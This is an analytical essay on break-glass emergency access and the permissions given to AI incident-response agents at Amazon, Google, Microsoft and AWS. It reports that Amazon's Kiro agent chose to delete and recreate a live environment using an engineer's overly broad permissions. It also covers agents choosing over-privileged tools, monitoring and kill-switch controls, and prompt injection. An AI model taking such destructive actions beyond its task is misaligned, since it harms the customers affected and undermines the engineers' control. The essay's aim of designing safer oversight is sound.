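The benefit of wider access also depends on how often outages lock Cloudflare's staff out. If staged releases make such outages rare, the emergency routes will be needed less often, but the daily risk of theft will stay the same. Wider access is therefore easiest to defend if the routes stay closed until someone declares an incident, and if declaring one alerts people who can object.

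Reviewing emergency access after the fact matters more when more people have it, but Cloudflare has published very little about such reviews. In its repair plan, it promised faster access "while maintaining our security requirements", and when it announced that the work was complete, it described tools, drills and communication with customers. In neither document did it say who examines a use of emergency access, how soon, or what happens if the use was unjustified. Outsiders can't tell whether Cloudflare has strict reviews, though it may well have them, since it describes detailed access controls elsewhere.

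Microsoft gives its customers more specific advice. They should set up an alert for every login to an emergency account and preserve the logs. Reviewers then decide whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check whether what the person did matched that purpose. An outage can also take down the logging system, so the emergency route needs somewhere else to save its records.

### Should an emergency account have standing privileges?

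Emergency accounts are among the security controls that security chiefs debate most, according to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts*. Much of the debate is over whether these accounts should have any permissions before an emergency begins.

Bistolfi and colleagues say an emergency account should only be able to request administrator powers, not hold them permanently. Microsoft instead recommends permanently giving each emergency account the most powerful administrator role. It describes how a company can lock itself out without any network failure if all its administrators must request their powers and an active administrator must approve each request. If the company has named no other approvers and no administrator is active, nobody can approve the first request.

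In *The Case for Zero Standing Privileges*, Bradbury takes a position in between. Bradbury, chief security officer of Okta, which sells login systems, wants companies to reduce standing privileges to "near zero", but accepts that they need a shared emergency account in case no administrator can get in. Bradbury also reports that attackers increasingly target accounts outside a company's central login system, because these tend to have weaker protection. Microsoft's emergency accounts can also be outside the central login system. However, malware on a personal device can't copy a physical key in a safe the way it can copy a password.

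The best practical evidence for standing privileges comes from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Flaster (2024) reports in *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)* that many organisations used emergency accounts with standing privileges to restart their systems. This is plausible because a computer that crashes when it starts can't contact a server to request temporary permission. But Flaster doesn't say how many organisations did this or show that approval on request would have failed them. The article comes from CyberArk, which sells products for storing the passwords of privileged accounts. Okta and the company behind the white paper by Bistolfi and colleagues sell temporary access, so all three companies have a commercial interest in the positions they take.

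Flaster also argues, against the stricter view, that many products promising to remove standing privileges only lend people an existing powerful role for a while. An attacker who takes over the system that assigns roles can still use that role. To remove the privilege completely, the software would have to create a new role for each request and delete it afterwards, which few products can do.

The disagreement is partly about how a company stores the account's credentials. Suppose that once every ten years a company's approval system fails during an outage and prolongs it by three hours, at a cost of $10,000 a minute. An emergency account that avoids this delay saves an average of 0.1 × 180 × 10,000 = $180,000 a year. If its theft would cost $50 million, the account is worth having as long as the chance of theft is below 0.36% a year. The chance may well be higher than that if an administrator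 regularly types the password into a laptop, but it is probably lower if the key stays in a safe and every use triggers an alert.

Approval on request is still the better choice for most emergencies, and companies can make it more robust by running a second approval system on separate equipment. Cloudflare's backup authorisation may work this way, but the company doesn't say whether the backup uses standing privileges. A second system can share a hidden weakness with the first, as Facebook's backup network apparently did, so there is still a case for keeping one or two sealed accounts as a last resort.

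The company then has to make sure that people use those accounts only when nobody can approve a request, and not when an approver has refused one. Software may be unable to distinguish the two cases during an outage, but a reviewer can do so afterwards by asking the approvers whether they received a request and how they answered it.

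## An Amazon coding agent that acted with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, companies in one part of mainland China temporarily lost Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI coding agent had caused the outage by deleting the environment it was working on, meaning the programs and settings behind the service. Amazon replied that the problem was an engineer's permissions. The engineer's ordinary permissions were wide enough for the agent to do the damage, whereas engineers at Google and Cloudflare had needed an emergency route because the ordinary one was closed.

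### Two accounts of the same interruption

The agent was Kiro, which Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. It can write code and, if its user allows it, run commands on live systems. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers let Kiro make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which said the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee said engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

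Amazon published a reply the next day, saying the event was extremely limited and had affected one service in one of its 39 regions (separate groups of data centres). Storage, databases and hundreds of other services kept working, and no customers contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon blamed user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

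Amazon and the employees agree that Cost Explorer went down in one mainland China region, that an AI tool was involved, and that the engineer had more access than intended. They disagree about the cause. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or mention a deletion, so the 13-hour figure and the claim that the agent chose the deletion come only from the employees.

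They also disagree about a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service" (AWS is Amazon Web Services, its cloud division). In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only something outside AWS, but Amazon hasn't explained what happened.

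The coincidence argument has some merit, because if most engineers use an AI tool, it will be in use during many outages whatever caused them. Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But the employees claimed more than that Kiro was in use. If Kiro chose the deletion, the outage required both that choice and the excess permissions, and each side is describing one of the two causes.

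The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) says that a person could have caused the same problem, but that an engineer probably wouldn't deliberately scrap and rebuild a system except in dire circumstances. People do delete live data by accident, though. On 24 December 2012, an AWS developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process that deleted some of the live data AWS needed to manage its load balancers, which spread traffic across customers' servers. Service took almost 24 hours to return to normal. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) explains that someone had wrongly given a few developers permanent access, when they should have needed approval each time.

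That supports Amazon's claim that the problem isn't specific to AI. It is also an awkward precedent, because AWS said in 2012 that it required approval for each access across all its services, yet thirteen years later an engineer again had access that nobody had intended.

Even if Amazon is right that agents make no more mistakes per action than people, they could still cause more accidents because they can do more in a day. Suppose one in 100,000 actions under an overly broad role is destructive. An engineer who takes 50 actions a day would cause an accident about once every eight years. At the same error rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cause one about every 100 days.

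### How the agent got the engineer's permissions

An agent needs an identity to log in to a live system, and the easiest one to use is that of the person who started it. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. When Kiro sent a delete command, the system only had to check whether the engineer's role allowed deletion, and the command went through because it did.

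Access rules for people rely partly on their judgment. An engineer may for years have permission to delete a whole environment and never think of using it for a small repair. An agent that inherits the role gets the unused permissions without the engineer's reasons for leaving them alone. A better model would make fewer bad choices but would still have the same permissions.

AWS told CRN, for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. But it asks the person using it, who may be in a hurry or trust its plan, and users can configure which actions need a prompt. AWS also publishes a setup in which Kiro runs without any interaction, with permission granted in advance to read, write and run commands. There, Kiro only drafts a fix, and a developer has to approve it before it reaches the live system.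 Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer in December approved the deletion at a prompt or had switched the prompts off.

The other check was a second person's approval. According to The Decoder's summary, Amazon normally required it for such changes, but the engineers in both reported incidents didn't need it. So even if the operator was paying attention, no one else would have been in a position to stop Kiro.

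AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* now warns customers that an agent assuming a user's role gets the user's full permissions for the whole session, and that investigators can't easily tell from the log what the agent did and what the person did. AWS recommends giving the agent its own identity, with the minimum permissions for its task. When the agent works for someone, it passes along a signed statement of who that person is, and the system also applies that person's limits. If the engineer may read, restart and delete, but the agent's task only requires reading and restarting, the agent can't delete anything.

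In this case, the agent needed its own access limit. In December 2026, AWS previewed a service that gives each agent an identity "with no more access than the person it's working for" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, 2026). That rule alone would not have protected Cost Explorer, because the engineer already had too much access. KBY Technologies points out that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's access, however its identity is labeled.

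### Why this was not break-glass access

None of the published accounts mention a declared emergency or a deliberate bypass. The engineer had standing access that was too broad, and the agent used it. A deletion under the engineer's ordinary role needed no special reason and would have looked like any other authorised action to someone reviewing the log.

Amazon examined the event because a service had failed. AWS says it reviews incidents whether or not they affect customers, but someone has to notice an incident first. If the agent had deleted an old backup, the loss might have gone unnoticed until the company needed the backup. A review limited to break-glass access could miss such a case, as it could the snooping at HagaZiekenhuis.

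Urgency would have been a poor reason to skip the second approval. Suppose a colleague needed ten minutes to check Kiro's plan, and each minute of waiting did as much harm as a minute of the later outage. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if the check had more than about a 1.3% chance (10 ÷ 780) of preventing the 13-hour outage. If the original issue was milder than the outage, an even smaller chance would have justified the wait.

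### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it trained staff and added many safeguards after the December event, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The Decoder sees a tension between these measures and Amazon's claim that a user simply made an error. The tension seems slight, since peer review is a natural response to a mistake in access control and Amazon responded similarly in 2012. However, the new rule suggests that an engineer could previously get into at least some live systems without a colleague's agreement.

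A separate dispute over Amazon's retail website followed in March 2026. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, an internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes a note, obtained by CNBC, from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

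Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. Amazon also says that the incidents did not involve AWS and that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

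The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reported a broader 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The report is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change, however the engineer wrote it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, since reviewers don't have to establish how much of a change came from an AI tool.

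### The case again with a read-only agent

If Kiro had worked under a separate identity that could read the live system but not change it, its attempt to delete the environment would have failed with an error. This safeguard would have worked even if nobody had foreseen that particular mistake.

The team that runs Kiro's own service now uses an agent in this way to investigate incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent searched the logs with read-only access and posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step in under 14 minutes. The on-call engineer then decided what to do. The example shows that an agent can be useful in an incident without permission to change the live system, but not how often the diagnoses are right, because Somarouthu works on the product and chose to describe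 a success.

The limit could still fail in two ways. The agent might recommend the deletion, and an engineer with a broad role might carry it out. Amazon says something like this happened in the retail incident, where a person acted on a tool's bad advice. Engineers might also add permissions each time the agent gets an error, until it can delete things after all. AWS warns that agents' permissions can grow steadily this way without any single review catching it. Giving the agent a separate identity, as Google also does with its agents, helps investigators see which actions were the agent's, but only the narrow permissions prevent the deletion.

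### The case again with approval from a person

With just-in-time access, the outcome depends on what the approver is asked to approve. An engineer might request an hour's access so that Kiro can repair Cost Explorer. A colleague would probably agree, because the request is reasonable and neither of them knows yet that Kiro will delete the environment. Kiro could then delete it using the approved access.

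AWS said that requiring approval for access in each incident would have prevented the 2012 deletion. That is convincing, because the developer didn't mean to touch live data and would have had no reason to request access to it. The argument is less convincing for Kiro, because the engineers apparently meant it to change the live system and so would have had a reason to request access. Amazon's new peer review for production access may also fail to prevent a similar incident if the peer approves only the access and not the specific action.

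Requiring a colleague to approve the specific command would very probably have prevented the deletion. The colleague would have seen a request to delete the environment behind a service that customers were using, and would at least have asked why. Such approvals needn't create much work. On Somarouthu's team, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. If another agent had the same mix, a person would have to approve about 31 of every 1,000 calls. If most of those were trivial, the approver could still grow tired of checking them and might approve a dangerous one without reading it carefully.

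Fixed rules can replace some of these approvals. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's written policies into rules and enforces them on agents. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, explains that the service aims to keep agents from constantly waiting for people. A rule against deleting live environments would have stopped Kiro at any hour, if someone had thought to write it. KBY Technologies reports that Greenlight starts with rules against problems such as data sharing and privilege escalation, in which a program gains permissions it shouldn't have. Kiro's reported deletion involved neither, since Kiro used permissions it already had.

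### The case again with a bypass and a later review

In the third arrangement, the agent normally has no right to delete, but the engineer can override the limit by declaring an emergency and giving a reason. This requirement might have made the engineer hesitate, especially over a tool for viewing costs. But if the engineer had gone ahead, reviewers could only have explained the deletion afterward. An immediate alert would hardly have helped, because a program can delete an environment before a person reads the alert, which might take several minutes.

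The reviewer would have had a better explanation than Amazon's ordinary controls provided, including the engineer's stated reason and a record of when the bypass began, and could have asked whether the situation was urgent. If the agent had had a separate identity, the log would also have shown whether the engineer or Kiro issued the command.

A later review could limit the damage only if the company could also undo the action quickly, as Povey required for questionable actions. A saved copy isn't enough if nobody has practised restoring it. In 2012, AWS's first attempt to restore the deleted data failed after several hours, and the team didn't have a usable copy until more than 14 hours after the deletion.

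## Google's incident-response agent and the limits on what it may do

Google has an AI agent that investigates incidents in its live systems and, in minor cases, acts on them without asking anyone. Google calls it AI Operator. In the Cost Explorer incident, Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions. AI Operator has an identity of its own and can't change a live system directly. It has to send a request to a second program, which checks the request and carries it out. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe the arrangement for Google. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.)

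AI Operator is an incident-response agent, an AI system that investigates faults in live systems and proposes or carries out mitigations. A mitigation reduces the harm of an incident, for example by moving traffic away from faulty machines, whether or not it removes the cause.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a service starts returning errors in one cell, a group of machines that Google manages as a unit, and monitoring software raises an alert. Before the alert reaches a person, a read-only system called AI Alert spends about two minutes gathering context, such as recent software releases, logs and similar past incidents. It adds its findings to the alert, with links to the evidence.

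AI Operator then runs several investigations at once. It forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents. It can also start sub-agents to examine one part more closely. The on-call engineer can read its reasoning on a screen, and comment or redirect it there.

Once AI Operator settles on a cause, it chooses a mitigation. Here it might drain the cell, which means taking it off the load balancer's list so that traffic goes elsewhere. An engineer must first accept the proposal for critical operations, but AI Operator can act alone on minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "critical" or "minor", so outsiders can't tell how much of the agent's work needs approval.

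After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it is done. If not, it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation. When it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts its whole investigation so that the engineer doesn't have to start over.

A cleared alert is an imperfect sign of success, because the errors may have stopped by themselves. Even if the drain stopped them in one cell, they may have come from a faulty release that is still spreading to other cells, so someone still has to look for the cause.

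### Five levels of autonomy

Google describes its agents' independence in five levels, from L0 to L4.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, manual | Raises alerts | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Approve and carry out every action |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also carries out the action | Approve each action beforehand |
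| L3, high autonomy | Also approves the action, in specific, well-defined scenarios | Handle new kinds of incident and those that take several steps |
| L4, full autonomy | Manages the whole incident and changes its plan when an action fails | Nothing, unless they choose to step in |

Moving from L0 to L1 requires little more than a tool that investigates. L2 requires confidence that the agent usually proposes the right action, and a safe way for it to act. The step to L3 is the critical one, because nobody reviews the action before it happens. L4 requires an agent that can work through several steps to handle an incident that no simple instructions cover.

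AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The distinction between L3 and L4 is unclear, though, because AI Operator already looks for a second mitigation when the first one fails, which Google lists as an L4 ability. So "L3" means that nobody approves an action, but it doesn't indicate how many actions the agent may take in a row. Google does require limits on how fast agents can act, and automatic cut-offs that stop an agent caught in a loop.

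Google decides whether an agent is ready for more autonomy by testing it every night on recent real incidents. Human experts have verified the best reference answers, which Google calls "gold" data. A mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. For example, if engineers fixed an incident by undoing a release, the agent must name the program and the version, not just answer "roll back". A separate AI model grades the agent's reasoning. For L3, the agent needs a sustained and statistically significant success rate on the gold data for that kind of incident, but Google doesn't publish the required rate.

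Such a test needs many incidents. If an agent handled 300 incidents of one type without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to handle about 3,000 without a mistake. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the number for any one type is presumably much smaller. The case for independent action is therefore strongest for common faults, which are also the ones Google most wants to automate.

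The gold data may contain errors too. Google collects many of the labels when an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated. Software suggests what the engineer did, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. An exhausted engineer may accept a slightly wrong suggestion, which the agent then has to match.

### The program that carries out changes

Google calls the second program the Actuation Agent, or Actus. It works like the safe proxies that Google's engineers use, with more checks on the state of the live system at that moment. A request goes through it in this order:

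1. The actuation agent offers AI Operator a registry of permitted mitigations, such as draining traffic or adding capacity.
2. AI Operator picks one and asks for an evaluation. The actuation agent fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It performs a dry run, which predicts the effect of the plan without changing anything.
4. It checks that the action relates to an open incident.
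5. It checks for other actions already under way.
6. If the risk is high or the live system is in an unusual state, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
7. It carries out the plan and keeps checking whether the mitigation has succeeded or failed.

The order of the checks in the middle is a guess, since Papapanagiotou and colleagues list them without ranking them.

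Google wants these checks to follow fixed rules, so that a change of AI model can't loosen them. An error in AI Operator's reasoning can still produce a bad request, but the requested action has to be in the registry and pass the checks. Deleting an environment, as Kiro reportedly did, would fail at the first step unless somebody had added deletion to the registry.

The check for an open incident keeps an agent that misreads an instruction from changing a healthy system, but it doesn't establish that the action is right for the incident. During an outage in one cell, a request to drain the wrong cell might pass, because the incident is open and the request refers to it.

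Google also gives every agent its own identity and grants it access only on demand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent with a developer's standing access could take down Google's services worldwide because of one bad prompt. The separate identity also lets investigators check the agent's written reasoning, which is only its own account of why it acted, against a record of what it did.

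### Draining a cell on a quiet day and at the peak

The risk of an action can depend on when it is taken. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use the example of draining a cell, which might be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. They give no figures, but invented ones can show why.

Suppose a region has five cells, each able to handle 100,000 requests a second. On a quiet day, each cell receives 50,000. One cell develops a fault and fails 10% of its requests, or 5,000 a second. If AI Operator drains it, the other four share 250,000 requests and handle 62,500 each, well within their capacity. The dry run shows this and no other drain is under way, so AI Operator can act alone. If it had to wait five minutes for an engineer's approval, which the engineer would almost certainly give, another 1.5 million requests would fail.

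At the regional peak, each cell receives 90,000 requests a second. If one cell were drained, the other four would have to handle 112,500 each, more than they can. They would start to fail as well, and a fault in one cell could become a regional outage. Google says the program verifies that capacity is available, so it should stop this drain no matter who requests it.

The downgrade to human approval is more useful for the cases in between. If each cell receives 75,000 requests, draining one would leave the other four at about 94% of capacity. They could handle that load if traffic stayed level, but not if it were still rising. An engineer might approve the drain, add capacity first, or move only part of the traffic.

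Waiting also does more harm at busy times, because the faulty cell fails more requests. At the peak it would fail 9,000 a second, or 2.7 million in five minutes. But an outage of the whole region would fail 2.7 million in six seconds. Waiting five minutes for an engineer would therefore be worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing a mistaken drain that led to a ten-minute regional outage.

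Two agents can also cause an overload with drains that would each be safe alone. At 70,000 requests per cell, the region can safely lose one cell, which leaves the others at 87.5% of capacity. If a second agent drains another cell in response to a second alert, the remaining three would have to handle almost 117,000 requests each. Both agents could have checked capacity before either drain began, so the actuation agent has to look for actions already under way.

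### Stopping every agent at once

Google's staff can also restrict all the agents at once, using what Google calls the "Red Button". They can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permissions everywhere. If they revoke L3 permissions, agents can still investigate and propose mitigations, but an engineer has to approve each mitigation. Google intends these controls for catastrophic, complex outages, in which the agents may be working from incorrect monitoring data and many of them may react to the same fault.

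Pausing an action has its own risks, because it may leave the system halfway through a change, with some traffic moved and some not. Google requires that staff can interrupt any action by an agent, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe what happens to a half-finished one. They also don't say who may interrupt an action, how often staff practise doing so, or whether they can do it when the normal login system is down. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching their tools in that situation. A failure of the actuation agent is less worrying here, because AI Operator can't change anything without it.

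Once staff have stopped the agents, people have to do the work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to design the agents' limits and tests instead. This is reasonable for routine incidents, because there will be too many for people to handle if Google's developers produce four times as much code, as the company expects. But it fits poorly with the Red Button, because if agents have drained every cell for two years, the engineer who takes over in the worst outage may not have drained one by hand in that time. Google already sets a maximum interval between practice sessions for emergency access, and could do the same for the mitigations it hands to agents.

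### What Google's figures measure

Google reports two reductions in the average time to mitigate an incident, both from tools that help people. The first tool, Incident Hypothesis, suggests one likely cause and ways to verify it, and the engineer does the rest. Google compared incidents with and without the tool in a controlled test and found a 10% reduction.

The second, Investigation Dashboards, collects the relevant evidence on one screen. Google reports a reduction of roughly 44% for "supported incidents" but doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Those incidents may be the kind that engineers can resolve quickly once they have the right evidence, so the figure probably wouldn't apply to all incidents. Google also reports that machine learning increased the number of anomalies found by 195%, which helps only if enough of them matter.

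Google has published no error rate for the actions that AI Operator takes alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that it has "successfully run across thousands of incidents", but they don't say how many of these involved an independent action, or how many actions failed or made matters worse. They show one case where it diagnosed the fault correctly and one where it didn't. In the second, another AI model critiqued its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

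An overall error rate would be of limited use because it wouldn't show how serious the errors were. If AI Operator acted alone 1,000 times a month and did harm in 0.5% of cases, it would cause five incidents a month. Those could be five needless restarts of a small program, which would hardly matter, or five overloaded regions, which would be a disaster. It would be more useful to know how often each type of mitigation went wrong and how much harm it did, along with how often the actuation agent downgraded a request and what the engineer then decided.

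### An agent that mostly reads

The Kiro triage agent that Somarouthu describes leaves the decisions to an engineer, so in Google's terms it is close to L1. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read information, but a single one of the others can do harm. The team's main protection is the agent's read-only access to the live systems.

Such an agent can still do work that people would skip. In one incident, an alarm about a new AI model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched every error with the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two groups of servers. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. Somarouthu notes that an engineer could have done the same, but would be unlikely to do it across dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

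The team also had to coordinate its agents, because it starts a separate session for each ticket and ten agents may investigate the same incident at once. A shared record ensures that they send only one report to the team responsible. Agents that don't know about each other can each act reasonably and still send duplicate reports, which are a nuisance, or perform two drains at the same time, which can cause an outage.

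### Microsoft's and Amazon's permission models

Microsoft sells a similar agent, Azure SRE Agent, to its cloud customers. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has its own identity with one of two permission levels. A "Reader" agent can examine the customer's systems, and a "Privileged" agent can also change them.

A separate setting determines whether an administrator has to approve each change before the agent makes it to the customer's Azure systems. Review mode requires this approval, while in Autonomous mode the agent makes the change and reports it. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for incidents in live systems but lists Autonomous as the default for a new incident response plan. A customer who chose Privileged and kept that default would have an agent that changes live systems without asking.

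Review mode can require a second person's approval. In an example from Microsoft's *User roles*, an engineer asks the agent to fix a setting. The agent drafts a plan but can't go ahead until a manager with the administrator role approves it. Even in review mode, the agent can send emails or post messages without approval unless the customer adds further rules.

A Reader agent that needs to make a change can ask to borrow an administrator's permissions, a form of just-in-time access, and afterwards it returns to its own identity. But Microsoft says that in a deep investigation, the agent reuses the borrowed permissions for all operations until the task ends. Unless each later change also needs approval, an administrator who approves a restart may be lending permissions that also allow a deletion.

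Amazon's agent is more restricted. AWS DevOps Agent, since renamed AWS Ops Agent, originally couldn't change customers' systems beyond opening tickets and support cases. AWS counted this as a protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a log. On 25 August 2026 AWS added the ability to make changes, according to AWS's *What's new*. Customers have to switch it on, and those who do give up part of that protection and rely more on the person who approves changes.

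The agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and AWS says that nothing runs until someone approves. The customer assigns the agent a role that sets the maximum permissions it can receive. After each approval, the agent receives temporary permissions for that operation alone, limited to actions on a list that AWS maintains. Even with an operator's approval, the agent will not delete resources or change the limits on its own permissions.

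Takayama (2026) tested this in two staged incidents, described in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. In one, the agent proposed restoring a missing firewall rule but couldn't do it because the action wasn't on AWS's list. In the other, it restored a network route after Takayama approved the change. A closed list therefore also blocks harmless repairs, which an engineer then has to make by hand. In December, AWS added instructions for running a longer plan one stage at a time, stopping it and undoing its changes (*Document history*).

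| Agent | Permissions it uses | Changes without a person's approval | Actions it can take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's AI Operator | Its own, on demand | In minor incidents, unless the checks find high risk | Those in a registry |
| Azure SRE Agent | Its own, or an administrator's for a task | In Autonomous mode | Any Azure command its permissions allow |
| AWS Ops Agent | Temporary ones for a single operation | Never | Those on AWS's list, with no deletions |

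### Closer to a standard change than to break-glass access

When AI Operator acts alone, its action is much like a standard change, because Google tests the agent on a type of incident, accepts a mitigation for it in advance, and doesn't require a new approval each time. Google Cloud describes the mitigations its engineers normally use as a "defined, closed, set", which includes draining traffic, undoing a release, restarting, and adding capacity.

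Microsoft follows the same logic in advising customers to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. That is a short trial, since a pattern that comes up twice a week would produce only eight approvals in four weeks. Even if all eight were right, the share of such requests that the customer would want to refuse could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. For rare patterns, it would be better to require a minimum number of cases than a number of weeks.

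AI Operator cannot bypass its controls as a person with break-glass access can, so it hands over to an engineer when an incident falls outside its limits. When an emergency worsens, AI Operator loses access through the downgrade to human approval or the Red Button, whereas an engineer can be given more.

The comparison works less well for an Azure agent with Privileged permissions in Autonomous mode. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. Nobody has approved a particular action in advance, so the agent's access is closer to standing access.

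Even at Google, advance approval covers less than it does for a person's standard change. An engineer who restarts a program under a standard procedure also judges whether the procedure fits the situation, but at L3 the agent makes that judgment. People get it wrong too, as when Cloudflare's engineers used their killswitch on a type of rule they had never tried it on. A capacity check wouldn't have caught that error, and a dry run would have caught it only if it ran the same faulty code.

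An agent's behaviour can also change with every new model or stored lesson, whereas a written procedure stays the same until somebody edits it. Somarouthu's team adds each correction to all of the agent's future sessions, and the team's system for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. *AI in SRE*, a companion article from Google Cloud, describes a system that teaches Google's agents by continuously extracting lessons from past incidents. Google uses its nightly tests to decide whether to release a new version of an agent. A lesson added between tests could change an agent's decisions before anyone has checked them, so it would be safer to hold new lessons back until the agent has passed a test with them, or to return the agent to L2 in the meantime.

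## Should an AI agent hold break-glass access?

Break-glass access would let an incident-response agent bypass its normal limits whenever it judged that an emergency required it. The case for granting it rests on four premises:

1. Some incidents get worse faster than people can approve a response.
2. Agents would act well often enough.
3. A company can limit or undo the harm when they don't.
4. Review afterwards catches whatever remains.

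Boris Tane, who is building an incident-response product, argues for something close to this in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026): agents should respond first to every alert and page an engineer only when they can't resolve it. Companies ignore many small warning signs because they aren't worth waking an engineer for, but an agent could check far more of them. Tane also argues that agents now write code faster than people can work out what broke.

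Under Tane's proposal, a company could make agents its first responders without giving them break-glass access. When an agent finds a fault it can fix, it either repairs the fault automatically or opens a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. An automated repair requires permission to act, but not to bypass limits. As a first step, Tane suggests giving an agent read access to monitoring data and letting it investigate one noisy alert.

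### Is approval too slow?

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, reports that attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. But approval is only one step in responding to an attack, and other steps often take longer.

Suppose an agent diagnoses an outage in 13 minutes, about as long as Amazon's triage agent took in its published example, and then waits two more minutes for approval. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that investigates failures in the company's software testing systems and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

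If the outage costs $10,000 a minute, waiting two minutes for review costs $20,000. For the fix in the earlier cost-of-delay example, review saves an expected $50,000, so the agent should wait. Acting at once is better only if the outage costs more than $25,000 a minute, or if the fix has less than a 2% chance of doing harm instead of 5%.

The 13-minute diagnosis costs $130,000 in the same outage. Cutting it to 11 minutes would save as much as removing the approval step, and a person would still check the agent's proposal. The agent could also page the approver when it starts investigating, so that they are ready to read the proposal when it arrives.

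Faster incidents don't much strengthen the case for giving an AI agent break-glass access. If a fault starts on one of 10,000 servers and doubles its reach every minute, it will have reached 8,192 servers by the end of a 13-minute diagnosis, and skipping approval can save at most the remaining 1,808. Such a fault needs an automatic response within seconds, such as the reversals built into Cloudflare's staged releases. A company can approve that response in advance as a standard change.

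The premise is more convincing when nobody is available to give approval. If the only on-call engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up and log in, the wait costs $200,000, four times what review is worth. Adding a second on-call engineer would fix this, but Tane wants to let engineers sleep. During the Rogers outage, staff couldn't even call one another for hours.

But an agent might not have done any better at Rogers. It needs a connection to its AI model, the monitoring data and the equipment it is meant to repair, and nobody at Rogers could reach that equipment remotely. A company could host the agent on a separate network, but that network would have to be as independent as the emergency routes the company builds for people. Break-glass access for an agent would therefore help in a fairly small group of incidents, where the harm grows over tens of minutes, no prearranged response fits, and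 the agent can reach the system but no qualified person can be reached.

### Do agents use more power than they need?

An agent with break-glass access has to recognise when its ordinary tools are good enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on this in 544 simulated tasks, in fields such as health care, databases and computing infrastructure. In each task the agent could choose among six tools. Three had ordinary permissions, and three had more power than the task required, for example because they used administrator rights or skipped a safety check. Two AI models and human reviewers checked beforehand that each of the six tools could complete the task.

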